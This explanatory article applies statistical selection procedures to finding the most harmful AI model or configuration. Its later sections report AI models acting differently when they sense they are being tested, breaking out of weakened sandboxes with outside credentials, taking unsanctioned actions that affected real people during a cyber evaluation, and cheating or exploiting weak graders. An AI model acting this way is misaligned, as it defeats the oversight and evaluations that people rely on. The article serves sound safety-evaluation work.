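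To save judgments, the procedure uses a language model to predict which prompts are likely to separate A from B, and draws those prompts more often. This would distort the win rate, so each update also includes the ratio of the prompt's intended frequency to its frequency under this sampling. Poor predictions may waste judgments but do not affect the error guarantee. In tests, choosing prompts this way took fewer judgments than random sampling in only 57% to 59% of trials. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found on synthetic data that random sampling of questions sometimes does better than more adaptive rules.

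A sorting algorithm then builds a full ranking by requesting comparisons one at a time. If the error probabilities of all the comparisons it might request add up to at most 5%, the ranking has at least a 95% chance of matching the one that error-free comparisons would produce. The procedure allows larger error probabilities where a comparison is expensive or the models are nearly tied. The table compares this version, using the quicksort algorithm, with Bradley–Terry ranking, a standard method that uses all the judgments. Agreement is the average share of human preferences that match the ranking.

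| Data set | Models | Share of judgments used | Agreement | Agreement with all judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

In the separate tests of single pairs, the procedure picked the right winner in about 92% of cases on LMArena, 86% on PPE and 97% on UltraFeedback. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the low figure for PPE to its having fewer than 100 judgments per pair. The guarantee limits the chance of reaching the threshold for the wrong model, so it does not cover a pick the tester makes because the data ran out.

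Another anytime-valid procedure, SERPANT, limits the chance of making any false claim about which of two models is better, however often the tester checks the results. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its sampling as a tournament that concentrates on the pairs hardest and most important to separate. SERPANT can also identify a group of top models instead of producing a full ranking.

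Pairwise judgments can form a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No model then beats all the others, and the order of the comparisons can decide the winner. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found many such cycles in the LMArena and PPE data. Mean scores avoid this problem because there is always a highest true mean, even if it is shared. A tester who wants the configuration with the highest mean harm score therefore needs scores for individual responses.

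## Choosing the margin by weighing sampling cost against wrong choices

Every indifference-zone procedure asks the user for δ, and δ does three jobs at once:

- It is the smallest difference the tester considers worth detecting.
- It marks the border beyond which the PCS guarantee applies.
- It fixes the bill, because the sample size grows with 1/δ².

These jobs can require different values of δ. With a PGS guarantee, a tester who would accept a pick up to 5 points below the most harmful configuration can set δ = 5, even if the top two are closer than that. With only a PCS guarantee, the tester may need a smaller δ, because that guarantee holds only when the top two are at least δ apart. And if the tester can run only 50 trials of each configuration in the running example, the smallest δ that Bechhofer's formula allows is 8.6.

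### How users set δ in practice

The usual definition of δ, which Hong and colleagues also give, doesn't include a way to choose its value. Fan and Hong (2014), in *A Frequentist Selection-of-the-Best Procedure Without Indifference Zone*, write that users often find δ hard to specify and may choose a cautious value, which leads to excessive sampling.

Some experimenters start from the budget instead. In the documentation for its online experiment tool, Spotify advises an experimenter who usually has 10,000 users to calculate the smallest effect that this sample can reliably detect, then decide whether it is small enough for the business. If not, the experimenter can switch to a metric with less variance or adjust the error probabilities. For the tester with 50 trials of each configuration, a grading method that halved σ would reduce the margin from 8.6 points to 4.3. Raising α from 5% to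 10% would only reduce it to 7.4.

Other users tune their settings by trial and error. *Simulation Strategies for an Efficient Local Search to solve Stochastic Scheduling Problems* tunes the indifference-zone rule for a machine-scheduling problem and arrives at an error probability of 20%. This is much higher than the usual 5%, but the search makes hundreds of thousands of comparisons and can correct a bad one later. Such tuning weighs errors against computing time without assigning a value to either. It works because the researchers could run the whole search many times and compare the final schedules, which a tester who makes a single selection cannot do.

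### Margins chosen after seeing the data

Neuhof and Benjamini write that the margin can come from domain knowledge before the test or from the distribution of the observed scores. If it comes from the scores, they recommend splitting either the sample or the error probability α.

Observed gaps contain noise. Even if all five configurations had the same true mean, the leader would be about 3 points ahead of the runner-up on average after 20 trials each. A tester who used the observed lead as δ would set a larger margin, and so run fewer further trials, whenever chance had exaggerated the lead.

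To split the sample, the tester could use 20 trials of each configuration to choose δ, set them aside, and run the procedure on new trials. The usual guarantee holds because the new trials are independent of δ, but the first 100 trials do not count toward the selection. The tester could instead keep all the data by splitting α, so that part of the 5% covers the chance that the estimate behind the margin is wrong and the rest covers the selection. Reserving one percentage point for the margin raises Bechhofer's sample size from 150 trials per configuration to a little over 160.

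With Rinott's procedure and normal data, a margin that depends only on the first-stage variances needs neither remedy. Rinott's proof treats the sample variances as given, so the margin δ may depend on them but not on the first-stage means. Suppose the tester can run 500 trials in total, and every sample standard deviation is 20 after a first stage of 20 trials per configuration. Each configuration can have 100 trials, so the margin is hS/√N = 3.385 × 20/10, or 6.8 points. The tester can report with 95% confidence that the pick is within 6.8 points of the most harmful configuration.

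### Chernoff's objection

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to starting from an indifference zone. In *A Conversation with Herman Chernoff* (1996), he explained his view to Bather using tests of whether a normal mean is positive or negative. Wald had assumed an indifference zone around zero and tested a mean at one end against a mean at the other, an approach Chernoff called "rather primitive". Kiefer and Weiss later proposed minimizing the expected sample size when the true mean is zero, in the middle of the zone. Chernoff thought the design should instead minimize the expected total cost of sampling and wrong decisions, under a prior distribution for the mean.

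Gideon Schwarz worked out an early version of this approach, in which wrong decisions carried no penalty if the mean was between −1 and +1. Chernoff thought the absolute value of the mean was a much more natural penalty. The penalty for a wrong decision is then almost nothing when the mean is near zero and grows steadily as the mean moves away, so there is no threshold where errors suddenly begin to matter.

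The opportunity cost of picking the worse of two systems is the absolute difference between their means. PCS does not measure this difference. In the running example, picking B, which is 5 points less harmful than A, counts as the same mistake as picking E, which is 20 points less harmful.

Chernoff was discussing tests of a single mean, but Chick and colleagues extend the objection to selection in a November 2026 paper. They ask whether α should be the same when an observation costs a hundredth of a cent as when it costs $100,000. Their "economics of selection" procedures minimize the expected cost of sampling plus the expected opportunity cost of the choice.

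Adding these costs requires a common unit, usually money. In a clinical trial, the unit could be the number of patients who receive the inferior treatment. A longer trial gives that treatment to more patients but makes doctors less likely to use it afterwards.

### One unknown mean against a known value

Chick and colleagues first consider a choice between two alternatives, one of which has a known value. For example, a firm may be deciding whether to replace its plant layout with a new one. Let θ be the new layout's true advantage in dollars, which is negative if it is worse. Each simulated observation costs c and follows a normal distribution with mean θ and known standard deviation σ. The firm takes n observations and adopts the new layout if their average is at least zero.

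The average has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−|θ|√n/σ), and the firm then loses |θ|. The expected total cost is therefore

cn + |θ| Φ(−|θ|√n/σ).

The best n depends on θ, which the firm does not know. Chick and colleagues therefore use two steps to choose the n that minimizes the highest expected total cost over all values of θ.

The first step is to find the costliest θ for a given n. Let z = |θ|√n/σ be the size of the gap in standard errors. The expected loss from a wrong choice is then

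(σ/√n) × zΦ(−z).

As the gap grows, a wrong choice becomes less likely but causes a larger loss, so the expected loss peaks at an intermediate gap. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives Φ(−z) = zφ(z), whose only solution is z = 0.752. The expected loss is therefore largest when the gap is 0.752σ/√n. At that gap, the firm chooses wrongly with probability Φ(−0.752) = 0.226, and the expected loss is 0.170σ/√n.

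The second step is to minimize cn + 0.170σ/√n. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

n = (0.085σ/c)^(2/3).

This formula has no margin in it. To include one, Chick and colleagues consider only gaps of at least δ. This makes no difference as long as the costliest gap is larger than δ. But the costliest gap shrinks as n grows, and once n exceeds (0.752σ/δ)², it would be smaller than δ. The worst gap still under consideration is then δ itself. Whether the best n is that large depends on how the price of an observation compares with a threshold of about 0.2δ³/σ²:

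- If c is at or above the threshold, n = (0.085σ/c)^(2/3), as before.
- If c is below the threshold, n = (σ²/δ²) W(δ⁶/(8πc²σ⁴)), where W(x) is the number w for which we^w = x.

Chick and colleagues use σ = 100,000 and δ = 2,000, which puts the threshold at 16 cents. The formulas give these results:

| Price of one observation | Best n | Costliest gap | Chance of a wrong choice at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
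| $1 | 416 | $3,684 | 22.6% |
| 16 cents | 1,413 | $2,000 | 22.6% |
| 12.5 cents | 1,903 | $2,000 | 19.1% |
| 2.5 cents | about 6,770 | $2,000 | 5.0% |

At $1 per observation, the exact optimum is 416.45 observations. The firm spends $416 on sampling and has an expected loss of $833 at the gap where that loss is largest, for a total of about $1,249. A conventional design with δ = $2,000 and α = 5% would take 6,764 observations and have a worst-case total of about $6,864, more than five times as much. That design would be the best one only if an observation cost about 2.5 cents.

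Above the threshold, the margin δ does not affect the sample size n. Expensive observations keep n small, which makes the worst-case gap larger than δ, so excluding gaps smaller than δ changes nothing. Even δ = 0 gives a finite sample size, because a wrong choice between nearly equal alternatives does almost no harm.

The figure of 22.6% follows from the normal distribution and from a loss proportional to the gap, so it is the same for every σ and every price above the threshold. The chance of a wrong choice can be higher than this. With 416 observations and a true gap of $2,000, the firm chooses wrongly 34% of the time, but the expected loss is only $683. A firm that finds these error rates unacceptable probably has costs that the formula leaves out, such as damage to its reputation.

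A firm with a prior distribution for θ can minimize the average cost instead of the worst-case cost, as Chernoff proposed. For a normal prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of about $44,700, Chick and colleagues find that if each observation costs $1, it is best to take 207, with an expected total cost of $419. If the firm can stop after any observation, it takes 119 on average and the expected total cost falls to about $190.

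The worst-case formulas also apply to two systems with unknown means. Each system's number of observations should then be proportional to σᵢ/√cᵢ, so if the two have equal σᵢ, a system whose observations cost four times as much gets half as many.

This makes it possible to calculate how many trials a conventional design implicitly treats a point of harm as being worth. For two configurations with σ = 20, δ = 5 and α = 0.05, Bechhofer's formula requires 87 trials of each. This number minimizes the worst-case total cost if one point of harm is worth about 410 trials. A tester who uses these settings is therefore acting as if it were worth that many, perhaps without knowing it.

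### Chick and Wu's bound for several systems

With more than two systems and unknown variances, Chick and colleagues build on one of Chick and Wu's two-stage procedures from 2005, in which the user sets an upper limit on the expected opportunity cost. The user divides a constant ζ, which depends on the number of systems and the first-stage sample size n0, by this limit to get g. The procedure then follows Rinott's with g in place of h/δ, so system i gets g²Sᵢ² observations, rounded up, or n0 if that is more. Chick and Wu proved that the expected opportunity cost is at most ζ/g for all means and variances, so their guarantee, unlike Rinott's, has no indifference zone. Doubling g halves this bound but roughly quadruples the number of observations.

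Chick and colleagues choose g by cost instead of asking the user for a limit. If the first stage is small compared with the total, the expected number of observations of system i is about g²σᵢ². The bound on the total cost is then approximately

ζ/g + g² Σ cᵢσᵢ²,

and it is lowest at g = (ζ/(2Σcᵢσᵢ²))^(1/3). As in the case with one unknown mean, the firm then spends half as much on sampling as the worst-case bound on the loss.

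The calculation requires an upper limit on the variances. For any fixed g, the expected number of observations is at least g²σᵢ², which grows without limit as σᵢ grows. The worst-case total cost is therefore infinite for every g, so we can't choose g by comparing worst cases. Rinott's procedure also has no limit on its expected sample size, but this doesn't affect its guarantee, which covers only the chance of a wrong pick.

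Chick and colleagues offer several ways around this problem. If the user knows an upper limit for each standard deviation, such as 50 for harm scores between 0 and 100, they can use that. Otherwise, they can put the first-stage sample variances into the formula for g (the plug-in version) or use upper confidence limits for the variances. In the paper's experiments, the plug-in version did almost as well as using the true variances. Using confidence limits took many more observations and had a higher total cost.

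Setting the upper limit too high out of caution leads to more trials in Bechhofer's procedure, but here it leads to fewer trials and makes a wrong pick more likely. The higher limit raises the estimated cost of sampling, so g falls, while the second stage still uses the actual sample variances. If σ is really 20 and the tester plans for 50, each configuration gets only about 30% as many trials as it would with the correct limit.

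### Experiments against Rinott and KN

Chick and colleagues tested their procedures on five systems with a first stage of ten observations each. They ran Rinott's procedure and KN with δ = 10,000 and a PCS target of 90%. The price of an observation ranged from 1/16 to 64, in the same units as the means. They used three cases:

- In the slippage configuration, the best system led all the others by 10,000 and every standard deviation was 100,000.
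- In the second case, the means were 10,000 apart and the standard deviations rose from 50,000 for the best system to 100,000 for the worst.
- The third case had the same means, but the best system was the noisiest.

The slippage configuration shows why the price per observation matters. Picking a system at random has an expected opportunity cost of 8,000, and a PCS of 90% reduces this to 1,000. Rinott's procedure takes close to 5,000 observations to achieve this, whatever their price. At a price of 1/16, sampling costs about 300 and is clearly worth it, but at a price of 64, it costs over 300,000 to avoid a mistake that can cost at most 10,000.

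As sampling became more expensive, the two-stage economic procedures took fewer samples, which lowered their probability of correct selection (PCS). They also compared more favorably with Rinott's procedure, but no procedure had the lowest total cost in every case. Chick and colleagues recommend the plug-in version to users who want a two-stage procedure with a low total cost.

They also tested a sequential rule. After each observation, it estimates how much one more observation of each system would reduce a bound on the expected opportunity cost. It samples the system with the largest reduction after subtracting the price, and stops when no reduction exceeds the price. The rule has no proven guarantee, and its results were mixed:

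| Case | Sequential rule compared with the two-stage plug-in version |
|---|---|
| Slippage configuration | Higher total cost when observations were cheap, lower at the highest prices |
| Noisiest systems worst | Performed well, because it soon stopped sampling the weak systems |
| Noisiest system best | Higher total cost at every price |

KN had a higher total cost than the sequential rule when observations were expensive. When observations were very cheap, KN could do better, because the sequential rule stopped too early and often picked the wrong system. Chick and colleagues attribute this to the rule looking only one observation ahead, since a single observation rarely changes the pick even when a hundred more might.

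The formula has another weakness when the leading systems have similar sample averages. Suppose there are only two systems, both with a standard deviation of 100,000, and their averages are 1,000 apart after ten observations each. The standard error of the difference is about 44,700, so one system could easily be better by 50,000. But the rule treats the observed gap of 1,000 as the true gap and estimates that another observation would save only 0.22, so it stops sampling if each observation costs 1.

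### The case for a fixed guarantee

A user of Bechhofer's, Rinott's or Kim and Nelson's procedure does not have to assign a numerical loss to errors. Eckman and Henderson acknowledge that expected opportunity cost may be more relevant than PGS for business and engineering decisions, but note that it can be hard to interpret. An expected loss of 0.5 points could mean that the pick is always half a point below the best, or 10 points below in one experiment out of twenty.

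Fixed guarantees also do not require a prior distribution, whereas Bayesian procedures do and, as Fan and colleagues note, typically do not guarantee PCS. Chernoff believed that a coherent procedure must be Bayesian, but conceded that "we are not capable of carrying out that procedure". Chick and colleagues' worst-case version avoids the prior but still requires the price.

Choosing how many trials a point of harm is worth is a particular problem when the people who pay for the sampling do not bear the losses. In the example with two configurations, suppose the tester values a point of harm at 100 trials instead of 410. The best sample size then falls from 87 trials of each configuration to about 30, and the chance of a wrong pick at a gap of 5 points rises from 5% to about 17%. An outsider can check the arithmetic but has no obvious way to check whether 100 trials is a fair value.

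With a fixed guarantee, an outsider can read δ and α in the test plan, recalculate the sample sizes from the variances, and confirm that the tester ran the required number of trials. A tester can still save money by choosing a large δ. But δ is in the same units as the scores, so anyone who understands the scale can judge whether it is too large.

The firm in the earlier example could combine the two approaches. It could use its costs to choose 416 observations, then describe the design in conventional terms, as giving a 95% chance of the right choice when the true gap is at least about $8,060. Outsiders could then decide whether that margin is small enough without having to agree on what an error costs.

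## Setting the margin to find the most dangerous AI model or configuration

A tester usually looks for the most harmful of several AI systems for one of two reasons. The tester may have money for expensive follow-up work on only one system, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behavior) or designing extra safeguards. Or the tester may want to test only one system thoroughly and then claim that every system's mean harm is below T, the threshold at which someone has to act.

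If the pick only determines which system the experts examine, δ is the shortfall the tester will tolerate. A claim about T requires more, because it covers the systems that nobody examined closely, any of which may be up to δ more harmful than the pick.

### Tests of one configuration that stand for another

AI companies already draw conclusions about one configuration from tests of another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of the same language model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos has more permissive safeguards and only vetted users have direct access. Anthropic tested overall risk on Mythos 5.1 and used its conclusions when deciding which safeguards to give Fable 5.1. Version 5.2 comes in the same two forms (Anthropic, *Introducing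 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The tester needs no selection procedure in this case, because both configurations share one model and the one with fewer restrictions is probably the more harmful. That reasoning doesn't apply to five variants that differ in their prompts, tools or fine-tuning, because nobody knows beforehand which is the worst.

A claim about T also needs a number for T. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 falls short of its second biology threshold, which concerns help with developing novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees but complains that it is unclear what higher number would have crossed the threshold. The tests did produce numbers to compare. No report that the test teams wrote with the model's help scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working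 days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Other comparisons are in words, such as the description of Mythos 5.2 by METR (2026), an independent evaluator, as "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks".

The rules below for choosing δ assume that the tester has put T on the same scale as the scores. They are derived from the guarantees of selection procedures and do not describe how any laboratory or regulator works.

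### Why the margin uses up headroom

Suppose a selection procedure guarantees a PGS of at least 1 − α. The tester then runs fresh trials of the picked system and calculates an upper confidence limit U for its true mean, with a chance of at most β that U is too low. If both steps succeed,

highest true mean ≤ picked system's true mean + δ ≤ U + δ.

The left inequality fails with probability at most α, and the right one with probability at most β, so both hold with probability at least 1 − α − β. When both hold, every system is at or below U + δ. If α and β are both 5%, the tester can claim this with 90% confidence.

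To claim that all systems are below T, the tester needs U + δ to be below T. Suppose T is 50 in the running example. The most harmful configuration, A, has a true mean of 40, so its headroom is 10 points. Each point of δ leaves one less point of headroom for the uncertainty of the follow-up.

A PCS guarantee is not enough for this claim. Suppose the true means of configurations A to E are 40, 38, 30, 20 and 20, and δ = 7.2. Because A and B are within δ of each other, a procedure that guarantees only PCS may pick D. If follow-up tests of D then gave U = 23, the tester would conclude that all five configurations are below about 30 (U + δ), although A is at 40. Bechhofer's and Rinott's procedures are safe here because they also guarantee PGS. KN lacks a valid proof of PGS, so it is better suited to choosing where to send the experts.

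With Bechhofer's procedure, the tester needs less headroom when the winner has a clear lead, because Fabian's bound subtracts the observed lead from δ. If A leads by 4.5 points in a selection with δ = 7.2, the tester has to add only 2.7 points to U.

### Dividing ten points of headroom

Let w be the distance from the follow-up average up to U. The tester has 10 points to divide between δ and w, and making either of them smaller takes more trials. The total number of trials is

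c₁/δ² + c₂/w².

For Bechhofer's procedure with five configurations, c₁ is 5 × 2h²σ², or about 18,660. For a 95% upper limit with σ known, c₂ is (1.645σ)², or about 1,082. At the cheapest split, moving a little headroom from w to δ must save exactly as many selection trials as it adds follow-up trials. That happens when c₁/δ³ = c₂/w³, which gives

δ/w = (c₁/c₂)^(1/3).

The ratio is about 2.6 here, so δ should be about 7.2 points and w about 2.8.

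| δ | w | Selection trials | Follow-up trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 2,986 | 19 | 3,005 |
| 5 | 5 | 747 | 43 | 790 |
| 7.2 | 2.8 | 359 | 139 | 498 |
| 9 | 1 | 230 | 1,082 | 1,313 |

The margin gets most of the headroom because precision takes more measurements in the selection than in the follow-up. The selection has to measure five configurations and compare their noisy averages with one another, while the follow-up compares one configuration with a fixed number.

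These planning figures ignore rounding and assume that the tester knows both σ and the headroom. If the tester picks A, its follow-up average is as likely to be above 40 as below it, so U + δ exceeds T about half the time even though every configuration is below T. To raise the chance that U + δ falls below T to 80%, the tester would replace 1.645σ with 2.487σ in the formula for c₂. The best split is then about 6.6 and 3.4 points, and the total rises from 498 trials to about 642.

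Expensive follow-up trials change the best split between δ and w. If one trial with a human expert costs as much as 100 automated trials, c₂ is multiplied by 100, and the best δ becomes about 3.6 points and the best w about 6.4. These values require about 1,460 automated trials and 26 expert trials. The tester spends more on the selection so that the expensive measurement can be less precise.

### Bounding every system directly

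If the goal is to show that all five configurations are below T, the tester could calculate an upper limit for each one and check that all five limits are below T, without finding out which configuration is the worst.

The tester can report the highest of the five configurations' upper limits as a bound on all five true means, without correcting for having looked at five configurations. Suppose each upper limit has a probability of at most β of being too low. If the limit for the truly most harmful configuration is correct, that configuration's true mean is at or below the highest limit, and so are the other true means, since they are no higher. The bound can fail only if that one limit is too low, which has probability at most β.

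In the running example, a 90% upper limit with a width of 10 points takes seven trials of each configuration, or 35 in total. Selecting and following up takes 498 trials for the same confidence. Even at 95% confidence, direct limits take only 11 trials of each configuration, or 55 in total. Selection takes so many more trials because it has to tell A from B, which requires precision of a few points. The claim doesn't require telling them apart, and showing that both are below 50 takes less precision.

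So the objection holds whenever the tester can afford to run the decisive test on every system. Selection saves money only if that test costs much more than the one used for selection. By the formulas above, selecting one of five configurations for the experts to test is cheaper than having them test all five only if an expert trial costs more than about 190 times as much as an automated trial. With 100 configurations, the threshold is about 27 times.

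Direct limits from the cheap test can also be wrong. Suppose an automated grader scores every configuration 15 points too low. An upper limit based on its scores is then also 15 points too low, but the differences between configurations are still correct. Selection uses only those differences, and an accurate expert test then measures the level of the selected configuration. Selecting is therefore most useful when the cheap test is reliable for comparisons but not for levels, and a test of the level is too expensive to run on every configuration.

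### Keeping a subset when variants are nearly tied

Variants of one model may have nearly the same true mean, so picking only one can mislead people who act on the result. Suppose the tester adds safeguards only to A, and its mean drops from 40 to 10. B's mean is still 35, so the highest mean among the five configurations falls by only 5 points. If B's mean were 39, the drop would be only 1 point. Reducing the worst case requires adding safeguards to every configuration near the top.

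Gupta's subset rule suits this purpose because it keeps all the close leaders. It also removes δ from the claim about T. Suppose the tester applies the rule with 95% confidence, then runs fresh follow-up tests on every survivor and calculates a 95% upper limit for each. The most harmful configuration is among the survivors with probability at least 95%, and its limit is too low with probability at most 5%. If neither step fails, no configuration exceeds the highest of the survivors' limits. The confidence is 90%, as with the U + δ rule, but the follow-up can use all 10 points of headroom.

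The running example with 50 automated trials of each configuration leaves about 2.2 survivors on average. The three approaches then compare as follows, all at 90% confidence:

| Approach | Automated trials | Follow-up trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one configuration and follow up | 359 | 139 |
| Keep a subset and follow up on each survivor | 250 | About 23 |
| Follow up on all five | 0 | About 33 |

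The subset takes fewer automated trials and fewer expert trials than the single pick. A smaller δ can reduce the single pick's expert trials, but it requires so many more automated trials that the subset stays cheaper until an expert trial costs several hundred times as much as an automated one. The subset is cheaper than following up on all five systems once an expert trial costs more than about 26 times as much as an automated one. A single pick makes more sense if the main expense is a fixed cost for each system, such as paying a team of experts for the month they need to learn how one configuration behaves.

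*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) analyzed about 55,000 human judgments of which of two responses was better. Many apparent differences in rank were too uncertain to support an ordering, and the paper's method leaves such models unordered instead of breaking the tie arbitrarily. In an example with five models, the estimated ranking changed with prompt length and became less certain for longer prompts. These judgments measure preference, not harm, but harm scores could behave similarly. If so, the configuration with the highest mean harm score over all tasks may not be the most harmful one on long tasks, and a subset is more likely to include both.

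### A floor under the margin

More trials reduce random error but not bias. Suppose the test shifts each system's mean by an unknown amount of up to b points in either direction. The most harmful system may then look b points milder than it is, and the pick may look b points worse than it is. The procedure allows another δ between the apparent means, so the pick's true mean can be as much as

δ + 2b

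below the highest. With b = 5, a tester who sets δ = 5 has a real tolerance of 15 points, for 750 trials with Bechhofer's procedure. Reducing δ to 1 takes about 18,700 trials and lowers the tolerance only to 11. A margin far below 2b therefore wastes trials, and the money is better spent on making b smaller.

Only differences in bias between systems affect the selection, and the largest possible difference is 2b. A bias shared equally by every system cancels out, as with the automated grader that was always 15 points too low.

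For the claim about T, the tester also has to add an allowance for bias to U + δ. If the follow-up is unbiased, the allowance is 2b, which leaves nothing for δ and w when b = 5 and the headroom is 10 points. If the follow-up repeats the same biased test, the allowance is only b, because the pick's own bias affects both steps equally and cancels.

Language models that suspect they are being tested are one source of such bias. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two versions of Fable a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a single line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The added line reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, while the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results tentative.

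If another model took the shortcut in 20% of runs with or without the statement, Fable 5.2 would take it 14 points more often without the statement and 13 points less often with it. If real use resembles the runs without the statement, a tester who includes it will rank the two models in the wrong order, and more runs will only make the tester more confident in that ranking.

The size of this bias in an ordinary test is hard to determine. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that examine a model's internal states, and in 43% of transcripts the reviewers linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behavior or in which direction.

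Without such an estimate, we can infer little about b from these shares. If awareness lowers the harm score by 10 points in each affected transcript, the mean falls by 4.3 points for Mythos 5.2 and 3.2 for Opus 5. The difference of 1.1 points would have little effect on a comparison at δ = 5. But if awareness lowers Mythos 5.2's scores by 50 points in those transcripts and leaves Opus 5's unchanged, the difference is 21.5 points.

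The direction can vary as well. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how models respond to being judged, contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model's reasoning about being tested reduced its covert misbehavior. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest. The most harmful model in a comparison could therefore look less harmful than it is while a milder one looks more harmful than it is, and the 2b allows for this.

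### Three sandbox rates

AI agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), a Help Net Security report, covers Anthropic's tests of how often its models get around these limits. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

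Finding the worst of the three is easy. With about 30 scenarios per model, Mythos 5 would have the highest observed rate in practically every experiment. Telling the other two apart is a different matter. For two models and a 95% target, the number of scenarios per model is

n = 1.645² × (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967) / δ².

If δ is 0.2 percentage points, the actual difference between the two rates, this comes to about 42,000 scenarios per model. If δ is 2 points, the margin Neuhof and Benjamini used for differences in accuracy, about 420 scenarios per model are enough, and either model is a good pick.

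A difference of 0.2 points may matter to a company whose agents face a million such situations, because it amounts to 2,000 additional cases of an agent using something it shouldn't. But if the test made Opus 5.5 look just over 0.1 points worse than it is and Mythos 5.2 look better by as much, their true order would be the reverse, and the tester would pick the wrong model as the worse one even after running 42,000 scenarios. An effect of test awareness even a hundredth as large as the one peralice measured for Fable 5.2 would be enough to do this. Until the tester can show that the bias is too small to reverse the order, δ = 2 is the more sensible choice.

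Expensive tests rarely reach 420 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The observed rate is 21% and the 95% upper limit is about 34%, so w is 13 points. Reducing w to 3 points would take about 500 runs. If the institute also tested another model with a similar rate 43 times, the smallest margin for a 95% guarantee would be about 14 points. With so few runs, the test can detect a model that is far worse than the others but can't reliably rank similar ones.

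### Ratio margins for rare harms

An absolute margin works badly when harmful responses are rare. With δ = 2 percentage points, a model that causes serious harm in 0.1% of trials counts as equivalent to one that does so in 1.9%, although the second causes harm 19 times as often. A tester can instead set a ratio r and accept any pick whose harm rate is at least 1/r of the highest rate. If U is an upper limit for the pick's rate, the bound on every system's rate then changes from U + δ to r × U, and it holds with probability at least 1 − α − β.

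For two systems and r = 2, a simple procedure achieves this:

1. Run one trial of each system per round.
2. Stop as soon as either system has produced 12 harmful responses.
3. Pick that system.

Suppose A's harm rate is exactly twice B's and both are low. Each harmful response then comes from A with probability 2/3. B wins only if it produces 12 harmful responses before A does, which means at least 12 of the first 23 come from B. The binomial probability of this is 4.8%, so the tester picks A with probability 95.2%. A larger ratio makes B even less likely to win. If the ratio is less than two, either system is an acceptable pick.

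The guarantee holds however rare the harm is, but rarer harms take more trials. If the worse system's rate is 1%, the procedure takes at most about 1,200 rounds on average, and at 0.1% it takes up to 12,000. The procedure's length depends on how many harmful responses it collects, so a tester can run far fewer trials by choosing tasks that provoke them more often. The result then applies only to those tasks, and the system that is more harmful on them may not be more harmful in ordinary use.

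A margin set only as a ratio can also require too many rounds. Distinguishing a model that causes harm twice in a million trials from one that does so once would take about six million rounds, and few testers would care about the difference. Adding an absolute floor avoids this. If the tester is not concerned about rates below 0.1%, the procedure can stop after 18,200 rounds. In that many rounds, a system with a rate of 0.1% produces 18.2 harmful responses on average and has only about a 5% chance of producing fewer than 12. If neither system has reached 12 by then, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that both rates are below 0.1%.

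For the sandbox rates, a ratio margin of two leads to the same conclusion as the 2-point margin. Opus 5.5's rate is only 1.06 times that of Mythos 5.2, while Mythos 5's rate is about 12 times that of Opus 5.5.

### When equal differences are not equally harmful

Eckman and Henderson prefer a margin in the units of the score to a rule such as "among the top three", because a gap in those units has a clear meaning for the decision-maker. A gap in harm scores does not always have a clear meaning. Suppose a score of 100 stands for working instructions for a weapon. A configuration that scores 40 in every trial has the same mean as one that refuses in 60% of trials and scores 100 in 40%. Most people would consider the second configuration far more dangerous, but a procedure that compares means does not favor it, whatever the value of δ.

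The tester has to deal with this by changing the score before the selection. If severe responses score 1 and all others score 0, the mean is the rate of severe responses, and the tester can use a ratio margin. The tester could instead score each type of response by its actual harm, so that a 5-point difference means the same difference in harm anywhere on the scale.

The ranking can also depend on what the tester counts as harm. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which models do routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models. A tester might therefore pick a recent model as the most dangerous if every reach outside counts as harm, but an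 older one if only what the model does afterwards counts. Simple measures at deployment reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%, a 25-fold difference between configurations of the same model, so the list of systems to compare should include the configurations that people will actually use.

A large gap in scores can also reflect the test more than the models. On a benchmark of tempting shortcuts, peralice measured a cheating rate of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5. On closer inspection, the two models seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about equally often. The 20-point gap would exceed any reasonable δ, but it seems to reflect how well Fable 5.2 avoids recognizable traps.

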